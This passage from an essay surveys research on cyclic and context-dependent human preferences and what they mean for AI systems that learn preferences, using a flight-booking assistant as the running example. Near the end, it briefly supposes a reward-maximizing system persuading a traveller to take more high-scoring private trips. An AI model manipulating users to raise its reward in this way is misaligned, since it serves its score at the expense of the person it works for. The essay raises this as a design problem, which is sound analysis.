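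Tversky ran a first session with eighteen Harvard undergraduates. Eight of them tended to choose the gamble with the higher payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the one with the better chance of winning when comparing the two extremes. He invited these eight back for five weekly sessions. Over those sessions, each person chose between every pair 20 times, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

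Six of the eight students produced majority cycles. One of them chose the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. Another described the rule in an interview as taking the higher payoff when the chances are close and the better chance when they are far apart. When asked whether this could lead to cycles, the student didn't think so but wasn't sure.

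The results depended on how the gambles were spaced. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern Tversky had used for selection, but only six did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning, and eight when he narrowed the gaps between the payoffs.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky estimated how large a gap in ability each of 15 selected students would ignore and designed new applicants around that gap. About 31% of the triples were cyclic, compared with the 20% expected if the underlying preferences had no cycles and the 30% expected under the threshold rule. None of the students had noticed the cycles. One attributed them to a mistake, but called the rule a reasonable way to choose when he heard it.

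Tversky suggested that the same thing happens outside the laboratory. A car buyer starts with a basic model at $2,089 and adds power steering, a radio and power brakes because each seems cheap next to the total price, which rises to $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the basic car to the one with all the extras, which costs $504 more. Tversky doubted that such rules are irrational, since they save effort and usually give good answers when nobody has arranged the options to exploit them.

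### How common are real cycles?

Critics first questioned the statistics. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's significance test, and after they corrected it, only one of the eight students clearly violated the no-cycle condition. Using newer methods, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) put the number at three in *Violations of transitive preference*.

A deeper objection is that a cycle in the totals may not be a cycle in anyone's preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, describes a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places. Out of 30 offers of each pair, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays,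 and always picks the nearer place. Her preference is conditional on where she is teaching. The student's records omit her teaching location, so it is hidden context, meaning something that influenced a judgement but is absent from the data.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. If a person's ranking changes from day to day but never contains a cycle, then for any three options

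P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser just passes the test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Of 107 data sets that pooled different people's choices, 12 broke the limit, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. However, pooling can hide a minority who do choose in cycles.

Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed individuals' choices from Tversky's gamble experiment and four replications, with 116 participants in all. For 35% of participants, they found strong evidence for a model that produces majority cycles, and for 23%, they found strong evidence for one that breaks the stricter limit. The gambles were designed to produce cycles, so these percentages are not estimates for everyday choices. A model that weighs differences against each other fitted most of the participants with majority cycles better than a threshold rule did. Birnbaum (2010) likewise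 found few people whose choices between gambles matched any lexicographic semiorder.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) separates real cycles from noise by how long each choice took. People tend to choose slowly and erratically between options they value almost equally, so a cycle caused by noise should usually include a slow choice. In two existing data sets, 54% and 90% of the cycles consisted entirely of fast choices. A more formal version of the test, which allows for changing preferences and any kind of noise, also showed a substantial number of real cycles. The most common kind resembled the car buyer's, in which people accept a series of small trade-offs one by one and then undo them in a single large one.

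The layout of the options also affects how often people choose in cycles. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments in which people did so much less often when the display helped them judge each option as a whole. A booking page that prints "+$30" beside each upgrade may therefore encourage more cycles than a page that shows total fares.

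Real cycles seem to exist, but the best evidence for them comes from a minority of people choosing between specially spaced options. If a traveller's purchases form a cycle, the first thing to look for is probably a missing condition, such as the purpose of the trip.

### Flight comparisons that separate the three

The table gives each pattern's predictions. In the trade-off, JetBlue is worth $40 more than Delta, and Delta is worth $40 more than Spirit. In the interaction, these values hold on long flights, but on short flights Delta is worth $40 more than JetBlue. The threshold is $40.

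| Flights on offer | Trade-off | Interaction | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long: JetBlue $220, Delta $200 | JetBlue | JetBlue | JetBlue |
| Long: JetBlue $300, Delta $200 | Delta | Delta | Delta |
| Short: JetBlue $220, Delta $200 | JetBlue | Delta | JetBlue |
| Long: Delta $230, Spirit $200 | Delta | Delta | Delta |
| Long: JetBlue $260, Delta $230 | JetBlue | JetBlue | JetBlue |
| Long: JetBlue $260, Spirit $200 | JetBlue | JetBlue | Spirit |

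We can't tell the patterns apart from the traveller's original two trips if both were long flights. Repeating the $220 choice on a short flight reveals the interaction. The threshold rule shows up only when the last three rows are read together. Choosing Spirit over JetBlue at a $60 gap could mean that the traveller values JetBlue less than $60 above Spirit, but someone who has also paid $30 to move from Spirit to Delta and $30 to move from Delta to JetBlue can't have a fixed value for each airline.

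With only JetBlue and Delta on offer, a $40 trade-off and a $40 threshold predict the same choice at every price gap except exactly $40. Repeated choices could separate them if the traveller is not perfectly consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with $20 of value counting as one point, a trade-off predicts that the chance of choosing JetBlue falls gradually from 82% at a $10 gap to 56% at $35, 44% at $45 and 18% at $70. A threshold predicts a roughly constant chance up to $40 and then a sudden drop. Another test is to keep the gap at $60 and improve the JetBlue flight, for instance by removing a stop. A large enough improvement should lead a traveller who is trading off to choose JetBlue, but it won't affect one who takes the cheaper flight whenever the gap exceeds $40.

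These comparisons should all involve the same kind of trip, or a change of purpose could look like a cycle, as the adviser's timetable did. If the traveller picks Delta over Spirit 90% of the time and JetBlue over Delta 90% of the time, the inequality implies that any mixture of cycle-free rankings would have them pick JetBlue over Spirit at least 80% of the time. A share well below that would be evidence of a real cycle.

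## How choices change with the options and the setting

Under the threshold rule, the traveller's choice between two tickets depends on how far apart the fares are. Researchers have also changed people's choices between two options without altering either one, by adding a third option, rewording the question or asking at a different time of day. These changes, called context effects, create a new difficulty for a learning system. The traveller knows that fares matter and could say so if asked, but people often don't know that their choice depended on the other options or on how hungry they were.

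### The attraction effect

Suppose half of all travellers choose Spirit at $200 and half choose Delta at $230. The booking page then adds a $260 ticket for the same Delta flight, which nobody has a reason to buy. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three or more options makes each option's share proportional to exp(score). If 2% of travellers buy the new ticket by mistake, the model predicts that Spirit and the cheaper Delta ticket both fall to 49%. Many other models of choice make a weaker prediction, called regularity, that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one.

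Adding an inferior option can make people more likely to choose a similar, better one, which is called the attraction effect. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, where they asked 153 business students to choose between products in six categories, each described by two numbers. In one problem, a $1.80 six-pack of beer had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and a $2.60 six-pack had a rating of 70. The inferior option, or decoy, was a third six-pack that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. It was clearly worse than the first beer, but not clearly worse than the second, which cost more. On average, adding a decoy raised the share of the option it resembled by about nine percentage points, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoys.

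The effect was smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. About one in five of their choices between the two main options changed, and 63% of these changes were in the direction expected from the decoy effect. The favoured option's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. Huber and colleagues suggest that some students repeated their earlier answers. The decoy seems to have influenced choices that were already unstable.

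One explanation is that a beer rated 40 makes the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. A beer rated 30 should then be an even better decoy, but extreme decoys worked no better than moderate ones. A 1995 meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee did find such range effects, so the question is still open.

### The compromise effect

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option that is easiest to justify. They can justify an option because it is better than a decoy or because it is a compromise between two extremes. He tested this on 372 students by changing which product was in the middle. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair got 26% of choices when it was an extreme option and 48% when it was in the middle. This increase, called the compromise effect, averaged 17.5 percentage points across five product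 categories.

The effect occurred even when the third option was not for sale. Students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 hours but was more likely to corrode. When the page also described an unavailable 10-hour battery, 66% chose the 12-hour one, compared with only 40% when it described an unavailable 16-hour battery. Similarly, a sold-out flight at the top of a page could influence which ticket a user buys, and a booking assistant that records only the available tickets would miss this.

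Simonson also told half the students that their classmates would evaluate their choices. This made the attraction effect about 17 points larger, as his theory predicts, but it hardly changed the compromise effect. The need to justify a choice to others therefore explains only part of the results.

In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) used real products from a shop catalogue. People choosing between a $170 Minolta camera and a $240 one split evenly. When a $470 model was added, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% the $170 one. The $170 camera lost share and the $240 one gained it, even though the new model was more similar to the $240 one.

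Buyers may have learned something useful from the longer menu. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes one such rational explanation, in which people know how their tastes compare with other buyers' but not how much a feature is worth to them. Someone who considers themselves an average photographer could then sensibly buy the middle camera. However, Simonson and Tversky got the same result when everyone had first looked at the same five cameras, so learning what was on the market can't be the whole explanation.

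### Tversky and Simonson's model

Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, proposed a model in which an option's value has two parts. One part is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that depend on options the person has seen before. The other part comes from comparing the option with each of the others currently on offer:

value of x = weighted sum of x's features + θ × (sum of x's relative advantages over the other options)

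The number θ sets how much the comparisons matter. If it is zero and the weights are fixed, the model is an ordinary additive utility function.

The relative advantage of x over y is A / (A + D), where A is the sum of x's advantages across the features on which it is better, and D is the sum of its disadvantages across the features on which it is worse, with each disadvantage counted as larger than it is. The relative advantage is 1 if x is at least as good as y on every feature and better on at least one, and 0 if x is better on none. The model inflates disadvantages because people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, and it inflates large disadvantages by a larger factor than small ones.

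For example, suppose tickets on Spirit, Delta and JetBlue cost $200, $230 and $260. They score 1, 2 and 3 points for comfort and 3, 2 and 1 points for price, so with equal weights each ticket totals 4. Suppose also that a one-point disadvantage counts as 2 and a two-point disadvantage as 6. Delta is one point better than Spirit on comfort and one point worse on price, so its relative advantage over Spirit is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33. Spirit's relative advantage over Delta is the same, so the two tickets tie.

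Adding JetBlue breaks the tie in Delta's favour. Delta has only small disadvantages against Spirit and JetBlue, but Spirit has a two-point disadvantage against JetBlue, so Spirit's relative advantage over JetBlue is 2 / (2 + 6), or 0.25. Adding the $260 Delta ticket as a decoy instead helps the $230 Delta ticket even more, because the $230 ticket beats the decoy outright.

| Tickets on offer | Spirit $200: total relative advantage | Delta $230: total relative advantage | Predicted choice |
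|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit and Delta | 0.33 | 0.33 | Tie |
| With JetBlue at $260 | 0.58 | 0.67 | Delta (compromise effect) |
| With a second Delta ticket at $260 | 0.83 | 1.33 | Delta (attraction effect) |

The changing weights explain the influence of earlier options. In one of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, people chose between computers with different prices and amounts of memory. Of those who had first seen computers on which extra memory was expensive, 52% chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had first seen cheap memory. This could be sensible, since earlier prices show what counts as a good deal. But the same thing happened with gifts that combined cash and coupons for books or CDs. People chose the gift with more cash 73% of the time if earlier gifts had implied a rate of $5 per coupon, and 47% of the time if the rate had been $15. The earlier gifts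 gave them no information about how much they would enjoy a book.

Salience theory is a related account from economics. In *Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2012), buyers give too much weight to whichever feature of a product is furthest, in percentage terms, from its average across the options. Suppose JetBlue scores 11 for comfort and Delta scores 9, so each is 10% from the average. If JetBlue costs $220 and Delta costs $200, each fare is only about 5% from the average, so comfort stands out. If JetBlue costs $300 instead, each fare is 20% from the average, so price stands out. Salience could therefore make a traveller choose JetBlue only when the fares are close, even if they never adopted a threshold for the price difference.

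### Do the effects occur with real goods?

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect describe each product with two numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people tasted the products, saw photographs or read verbal descriptions. None showed an attraction effect. Some decoys seemed to put people off the option they resembled. When diluted grape Kool-Aid was added to a choice between grape and cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

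The researchers then presented the same gambles in two formats. People chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, and some also saw a decoy with a 23% chance of $507. When the chances were printed as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When the chances appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. A second pair of gambles showed the same pattern.

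Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate five earlier studies that had found the effect with more realistic products, including two by Simonson and Tversky. They argue this is because trade-offs between options are easy to compare in numbers but not from a taste or a photograph.

Huber, Payne and Puto, who had designed the original experiment to test an assumption of choice theory, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect*. They argued that the effect is robust when people notice that the decoy is worse, do not already strongly prefer one of the main options, and do not find the decoy so unpleasant that it spoils the option next to it. Mouldy fruit, one of the decoys in the 19 studies, may well have been that unpleasant.

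This reply defends the effect as a finding about choice but makes it less important in practice, since many real choices don't meet the conditions. Later evidence also suggests that the effect is narrow. *A zero attraction effect in naturalistic choice* (Trendl, Stewart and Mullett, 2021) used real films as the options and found no attraction effect.

Flight bookings are closer to the experiments that found an effect, because a booking page shows fares, durations and stops as numbers and often lists tickets that are worse than a neighbouring one in every respect. A frequent flyer who strongly prefers one airline should be hard to influence, but somebody choosing between two unfamiliar airlines may not be. The evidence gives less reason to worry about hotel bookings, where people look at photographs.

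### Choosing and pricing

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people can rank two options differently depending on how they are asked. They used pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet, but often put a higher price on the long shot when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

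Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or confusion were to blame, and in 1979 they published experiments designed to rule out both causes, but the reversals persisted. A common explanation is that asking people for a price draws their attention to the amounts of money, so they start from the $16 prize and adjust too little for the odds.

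A booking assistant could run into the same problem. Suppose it asks how much extra the traveller would pay for JetBlue, and the traveller says $50 but then keeps refusing JetBlue at a $30 premium. The answer and the bookings may each be stable, and differ only because the traveller was naming a price in one case and choosing a flight in the other. An assistant that missed this might treat the refusals as noise, or decide that the traveller's tastes had changed.

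Findings like these led Slovic, Tversky and others to argue that people often construct preferences when asked, using whatever method the question suggests, rather than report a ranking they already have. *Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) lists studies in which people's reported preferences changed with the instructions, the wording, the visual background and who they were with. If preferences are constructed this way, there may be no fixed ranking for the learner to recover, even if it has a perfect description of every option.

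This view is more convincing for some choices than for others. Someone who has flown JetBlue and Delta fifty times each can probably remember which they like better, while someone choosing health insurance for the first time has little experience to draw on and has to work out an answer on the spot.

*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* argues that the setting has less effect on the amounts people say they would pay than on their choices. An assistant that asks for a dollar amount may therefore avoid some effects of the options offered, but people give more weight to money when they answer this way.

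### Hunger and projection bias

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. The healthy snacks were fruit, and the unhealthy ones included crisps and chocolate bars. Some workers chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The snack would arrive at one of those same two times. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

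| When the snack will arrive | Chose while hungry | Chose after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon, when hungry | 78% | 56% |
| After lunch, when full | 42% | 26% |

The workers' choices depended on how hungry they would be when the snack came, which is a reasonable condition on a preference for chocolate. But their choices also differed by 16 to 22 points depending on how hungry they were when they chose, even though that was weak evidence of how hungry they would be at the same hour a week later.

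George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) call this projection bias, and they describe it with a simple formula. Let u(x, s) be the value of option x to a person in state s, such as hungry or full. Somebody choosing for the future predicts

predicted value = (1 − α) × u(x, future state) + α × u(x, present state)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the prediction is correct, and at α = 1 the person assumes that they will always feel as they do now.

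Suppose a worker values an apple at 6 in either state, and a chocolate bar at 10 when hungry and 4 when full. The apple is the better snack for after lunch. If the worker is hungry now and α is 0.5, they predict a value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 for the chocolate, so they order it. With these numbers, they make this mistake whenever α is above one third.

There is also evidence of projection bias outside experiments, in purchases people made with their own money. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing and found that customers were more likely to return an item if they had ordered it on a colder day. The effect was small. A drop of 30°F on the day of the order raised the chance of a return by about 4%.

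The function u(x, s) is what economists call a state-dependent utility function. It is the natural way to write a conditional preference, since the state can be hunger, illness, the weather or the purpose of a trip. However, a learner can't fully recover it from choices under uncertainty. Suppose a traveller will pay at most $40 extra for a refundable ticket. They may think there is a 10% chance that the trip will be cancelled and value a refund at $400 if it is, or think the chance is 20% and value the refund at $200. Both possibilities explain the $40, so the learner needs other evidence of what the traveller believes to tell them apart.

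With projection bias, the person is also wrong about their own u(x, s). A traveller who has just stepped off a cramped overnight flight might tell the assistant, "Always pay for extra legroom." The assistant could ask whether this includes short flights, and the traveller, whose knees still ache, might sincerely say yes. The preference depends on how they feel at that moment, but they can't report this condition because they don't realize it matters.

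People are sometimes aware of such influences. Simonson mentions that participants in an earlier study by Huber and Puto described the option made more attractive by the surrounding options as the "safe" or "compromise" choice. But a person who sees only one menu cannot observe what they would have chosen from another. Whether a learner should respect a shift that the person would reject on reflection is a separate question.

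### Learning context effects from data

If how much a person values an option depends on the other options available, a model that evaluates all the options together should predict choices better than one that scores each option separately. Joshua Peterson and colleagues tested this in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Science, 2021). They analysed which gamble people chose in each of almost 10,000 different pairs. They then trained neural networks to predict how often people would choose each gamble, with each network restricted to fit a particular kind of theory.

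The most restricted networks computed a gamble's value as its expected utility, but they could learn any utility function. Other networks could also learn how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory. A less restricted kind could compute a gamble's value in any way that ignored the other gamble. The least restricted kind processed both gambles together, and with this much data it predicted choices clearly better than any network that valued the gambles separately.

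Peterson and colleagues then looked for a simpler model that would do nearly as well. Their best one, called a mixture of theories, contains two utility functions and two ways of distorting probabilities. A small network takes both gambles as input and sets how much weight each function and distortion gets. In this model, people value gambles in a few fairly conventional ways, and the pair they are choosing between affects which way they use.

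The networks predicted the share of people choosing each gamble, so some of the apparent context effect could come from differences between people. If cautious and adventurous gamblers each have a fixed ranking, a single score per gamble may still not fit the whole group's choices. The result is strong evidence that scoring each gamble separately doesn't capture the average person's choices, but weaker evidence that each individual's values change from pair to pair.

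Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, asked 647 people to pick a seller for the same bathroom scale in two online markets, where the sellers differed in price and reputation. In the first market, 45% chose seller 3 and 40% chose seller 4. In the second, which had different competing sellers, 25% chose seller 3 and 53% chose seller 4. The standard model can't reproduce both results with fixed scores for the two sellers, because it keeps the ratio between their shares the same in every market.

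Their own model adds up three scores for each seller. The first is a weighted sum of price and reputation, with weights that depend on all the sellers in the market. The second reflects comparisons with the other sellers, and the third depends on the seller's position on the page. In their tests, it predicted choices better than earlier models.

Li and Zhao also point out that a learner can lose this information before training starts. Some methods turn each purchase into pairs in which the chosen item beats each of the others. A purchase from seller 3 in the first market becomes "seller 3 beats seller 4", with no record of the other sellers on the page. A purchase from seller 4 in the second market becomes the opposite pair, so the two purchases contradict each other in the training data.

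## Which changes of preference a learner should respect

Suppose a traveller takes an aisle seat on flights over four hours and a window seat on shorter ones. They also book Spirit at $200 over Delta at $230, but switch to the $230 Delta ticket when the page also lists the same Delta flight at $260. In both cases, a learner sees the traveller's choice reverse when the circumstances change. Most people would want an assistant to follow the first change and ignore the second, because being able to get up matters more on a long flight, while the traveller gains nothing from a $260 ticket they don't buy.

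An assistant that copies both patterns lets whoever designs the booking page steer the traveller's purchases. An assistant that averages over circumstances avoids this, but if half the traveller's flights are long, it concludes that they don't care where they sit and gets the seat wrong about half the time.

### Ranking options when choices conflict

The economics paper *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge what is better for someone whose choices conflict. It describes each choice situation by the set of available options, X, and an "ancillary condition", d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to which option is better. Examples are the order of a list, a default option and the moment of choosing.

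They suggest separating ancillary conditions from features of the options by imagining that somebody else makes the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. Similarly, an aisle seat on a six-hour flight is still on a six-hour flight whether the traveller or the assistant books it, so flight length belongs to the option too. A ticket's position on the page affects only the choosing, so it is an ancillary condition. By this test, how hungry the Amsterdam office workers would be when their snack arrived was part of the option, while their hunger when they ordered was an ancillary condition.

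Bernheim and Rangel then replace the usual idea of preference with a stricter one. Option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available:

x P* y if, in every situation (X, d) that counts and has both x and y in X, the person does not choose y.

Suppose the traveller makes these four choices:

| Tickets on the page | The traveller books |
|---|---|
| Spirit $200, Delta $230 | Spirit $200 |
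| Spirit $200, Delta $260 | Spirit $200 |
| Delta $230, Delta $260 | Delta $230 |
| Spirit $200, Delta $230, Delta $260 | Delta $230 |

The traveller never books the $260 ticket, so the other two are both better than it. But the traveller books Spirit over the $230 Delta ticket in the first row and does the opposite in the last, so neither of those tickets is better than the other, and the ranking is incomplete. An assistant that follows it would never book the $260 ticket but would have no guidance on choosing between the other two. The decoy is one of the options, but an ancillary condition has the same effect. If reversing the order of the list reversed the traveller's choice between two tickets, those tickets would also be unranked.

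The choice of seats creates no such gap, because an aisle seat on a long flight and an aisle seat on a short one are different options. Treating flight length as an ancillary condition would leave aisle and window seats unranked and lose the traveller's real preference.

The ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it can't contain cycles. Suppose a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. Offered all three, the person could not choose a because c is available, b because a is available, or c because b is available. This contradicts the theory's assumption that people always choose something. The traveller with the $40 threshold picks Delta over Spirit, JetBlue over Delta, and Spirit over JetBlue when offered two at a time. If they pick JetBlue when offered all three, JetBlue is better than Delta, Delta is better than Spirit, and JetBlue and Spirit are unranked.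 An assistant can then book JetBlue from the full list, since no option there is better.

The rule also never ranks another available option above the one a person picks in a situation that counts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking with this property ranks more pairs of options. However, counting more situations can remove comparisons from the ranking but never add them. If the traveller once bought the $260 ticket by mistake from the full list, both comparisons involving it would disappear, whereas a Bradley–Terry model would treat the purchase as noise.

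### Discarding suspect situations

Bernheim and Rangel recover some of the lost comparisons by discarding suspect situations, in which the person misunderstood their options. They may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly predicted the consequences. For example, when American visitors to the UK step in front of cars, we don't infer that they want to be run over, because they sometimes look only to the left even though they know that traffic comes from the right.

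Evidence that a situation is suspect has to come from outside the choice. The person may say that they missed something, or a simple test may show that they did. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that the person makes in a suspect situation and contradicts with their choices in other situations.

In the flight example, the analyst can complete the ranking by discarding either the first row or the last. Discarding the last row ranks Spirit above the $230 Delta ticket, and discarding the first ranks it below, so the analyst has to decide which page misled the traveller.

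If the traveller had missed a $45 bag fee on Spirit, the learner's decision would be easy. But a traveller who sees the decoy may read every fare correctly and know what each ticket includes. One could say that the decoy distorted their attention, or equally that the page with two tickets led them to give too little attention to comfort.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, make this objection with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to double its value, but we can't infer from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Infante and colleagues contrast this with energy tariffs, where suppliers sell an identical product, so paying more is clearly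 a mistake.

They also ask the reader to imagine somebody with ordinary tastes but perfect memory, intelligence and self-control. This person might still be more likely to take a cream cake if it were at the front of a cafeteria counter, because being drawn to a cake there need not involve an error of reasoning.

They criticize what they call preference purification, the attempt to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without reasoning errors. They argue that it assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without this assumption by appealing to structural rationality, which is roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. But a traveller could meet that requirement by always taking Spirit or by always taking Delta, so structural rationality alone doesn't determine which airline they should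 choose.

Following the majority of the person's choices doesn't settle which preference to respect either. Bernheim and Rangel point out that there are several ways to count choices, and that the person may think most clearly in a rare situation. If 19 out of 20 booking pages included a decoy, the majority of the traveller's choices would reflect the decoys.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest labelling disputed situations as provisionally suspect, so that anyone who disagrees can put them back into the analysis and see how the ranking changes. This makes the value judgement visible but doesn't remove it. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on how to infer what is good for people from conflicting choices, and want theorists to state their values openly. An essay published by LSE suggests presuming by default that conflicting choices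 are equally acceptable trade-offs, unless there are specific grounds for calling one a mistake. That seems reasonable for a $30 difference in fares, but less so for choices that involve addiction or a pension.

### Asking hypothetical questions

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from people's judgements instead of their choices. He distinguishes preferences that depend on facts, such as wanting to believe something if there are strong arguments for it, from tastes that vary with circumstances and past experience. For example, someone with such tastes may want apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends, or want an orange only after a week of apples.

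People have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, so Armstrong proposes that an AI system estimate how a person would respond to "one-step hypotheticals". Each is a short prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, that would lead the person to picture two situations and judge one better. Without sending any prompts, the system predicts the response to each as if it were the first the person had received in, say, a week. Keeping the prompts short and separate is meant to stop the system from changing the person's values while it learns them.

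One critic asked whether such questions reveal a hidden preference or force people to invent an answer, which they then defend to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. The system only predicts the answers, so nobody has to defend them later, and Armstrong expects even contradictory answers to contain information. But this doesn't show which of two contradictory answers the system should act on.

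Another critic noted that if somebody wants an apple today and an orange tomorrow, a modeller can easily forget that the preference depends on the day, and worried that modellers would also overlook less obvious conditions.

Armstrong also identifies a problem with asking people what they want only once. A person may want an apple now, expect to want one tomorrow, and in fact want an orange then. The Amsterdam office workers made a similar error when they ordered next week's snacks while hungry. One remedy is to assess people's preferences repeatedly. Another is to look for meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a person whose favourite film depends on their mood may not want to get rid of their moods, in which case a system should respect the variation.

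A reader of the proposal agreed that meta-preferences matter but suspected that people are most inconsistent about them. The reader added that many people want to be free to follow whims they can't explain, and that existing models handle this wish poorly.

### Values and the role of an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong starting point because people construct them from values and reasons. In its model, a person evaluates the options on each value, such as comfort or cost, then weighs the values against each other as the context requires, and then chooses. Sometimes the weighing fails and leaves two options unranked. On this account, the traveller takes an aisle seat because comfort matters more on long flights. Knowing this reason would let a learner guess what the traveller would want on a long train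 journey, which it could not do from the seat preference alone.

Adding the context to a reward function can also create a bad incentive. Suppose a system earns 10 points for a well-booked private trip and 6 for a well-booked business trip, and tries to maximize its total over the year. It could score higher by persuading the traveller to take more private trips, whether or not they want to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the system should rank outcomes only when they share the same sequence of contexts. It would compare airlines for a private trip but would not rank a private trip against a business trip. The traveller's own conditional preferences don't rank the two kinds of trip either. It remains unclear how to train large systems this way. The bad incentive doesn't arise for a simple tool that books one trip at a time.

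Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role. A good general-purpose assistant, for example, is unsure what the user wants and doesn't carry preferences from one context to another without justification. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, allows the user's values to change, and doesn't manipulate them. It may also refuse to harm others. They note that RLHF already works partly like this, because contractors usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they personally like it.

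This approach handles the decoy sensibly. A good human travel agent would point out that the $260 ticket is the same flight as the $230 one and then let the client decide. The agent can do this without knowing whether the client "really" prefers Spirit or Delta, but still needs to know that the client likes aisle seats on long flights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, so an assistant that follows norms must still separate real conditions from accidental influences.

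There is also a case for keeping preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves think a reward function can be adequate for narrow tasks such as travel planning, in which people usually know how to weigh cost against comfort. Targeting preferences also protects users from other people's ideas about what is good for them. A developer could decide that a good assistant always chooses the healthiest meal or the safest investment, and some users would disagree. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the developer can't call a user's choice worse without showing that the user made it in a suspect situation.

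A learner can allow for mistakes and still target preferences by using informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends this as an account of what is good for people, including against the objection about inner rational agents. This approach handles the missed bag fee well, since the assistant can ask what the traveller would have booked had they known about the fee.

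Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution, because the approach works when people's preferences change through learning something, but not when their values drift or they deliberately adopt new ones. A traveller who comes to prefer slow journeys by train may be no better informed than before. This limitation matters little when an assistant is booking next week's flight, but more when it keeps a profile of the traveller for ten years.

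### Three tests

A learner could test a change in someone's choices by telling them about it and asking whether they endorse it. It could also check whether the change persists when the wording and layout are different, or ask the person for a reason. The table shows how four changes would probably fare.

| Change in the traveller's choices | Would they endorse it? | Does it persist across wordings and layouts? | Can they give a reason? |
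|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle seat on long flights only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delta instead of Spirit when the page lists a decoy | Probably not | No | Possibly an invented one |
| Flight insurance only when a crash is in the news | Not if they learn that the risk is unchanged | Yes | Yes, but it rests on a false belief |
| A window seat on an occasional long flight, on a whim | Yes | Hard to tell | Not really |

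Reflective endorsement comes closest to intuition in these cases, but the answer can depend on when the learner asks. A traveller may decide at home never to buy the $60 upgrade at the gate, then buy it every time. If the learner asks at home which choice should count, the traveller will probably choose the one made at home. Bernheim and Rangel note that such a question is itself a choice situation, and that asking which answers to trust leads to a regress with no natural end. People can also endorse a rule without seeing its effects, like the student in Tversky's experiment who called his threshold rule reasonable even though it had made him choose in cycles.

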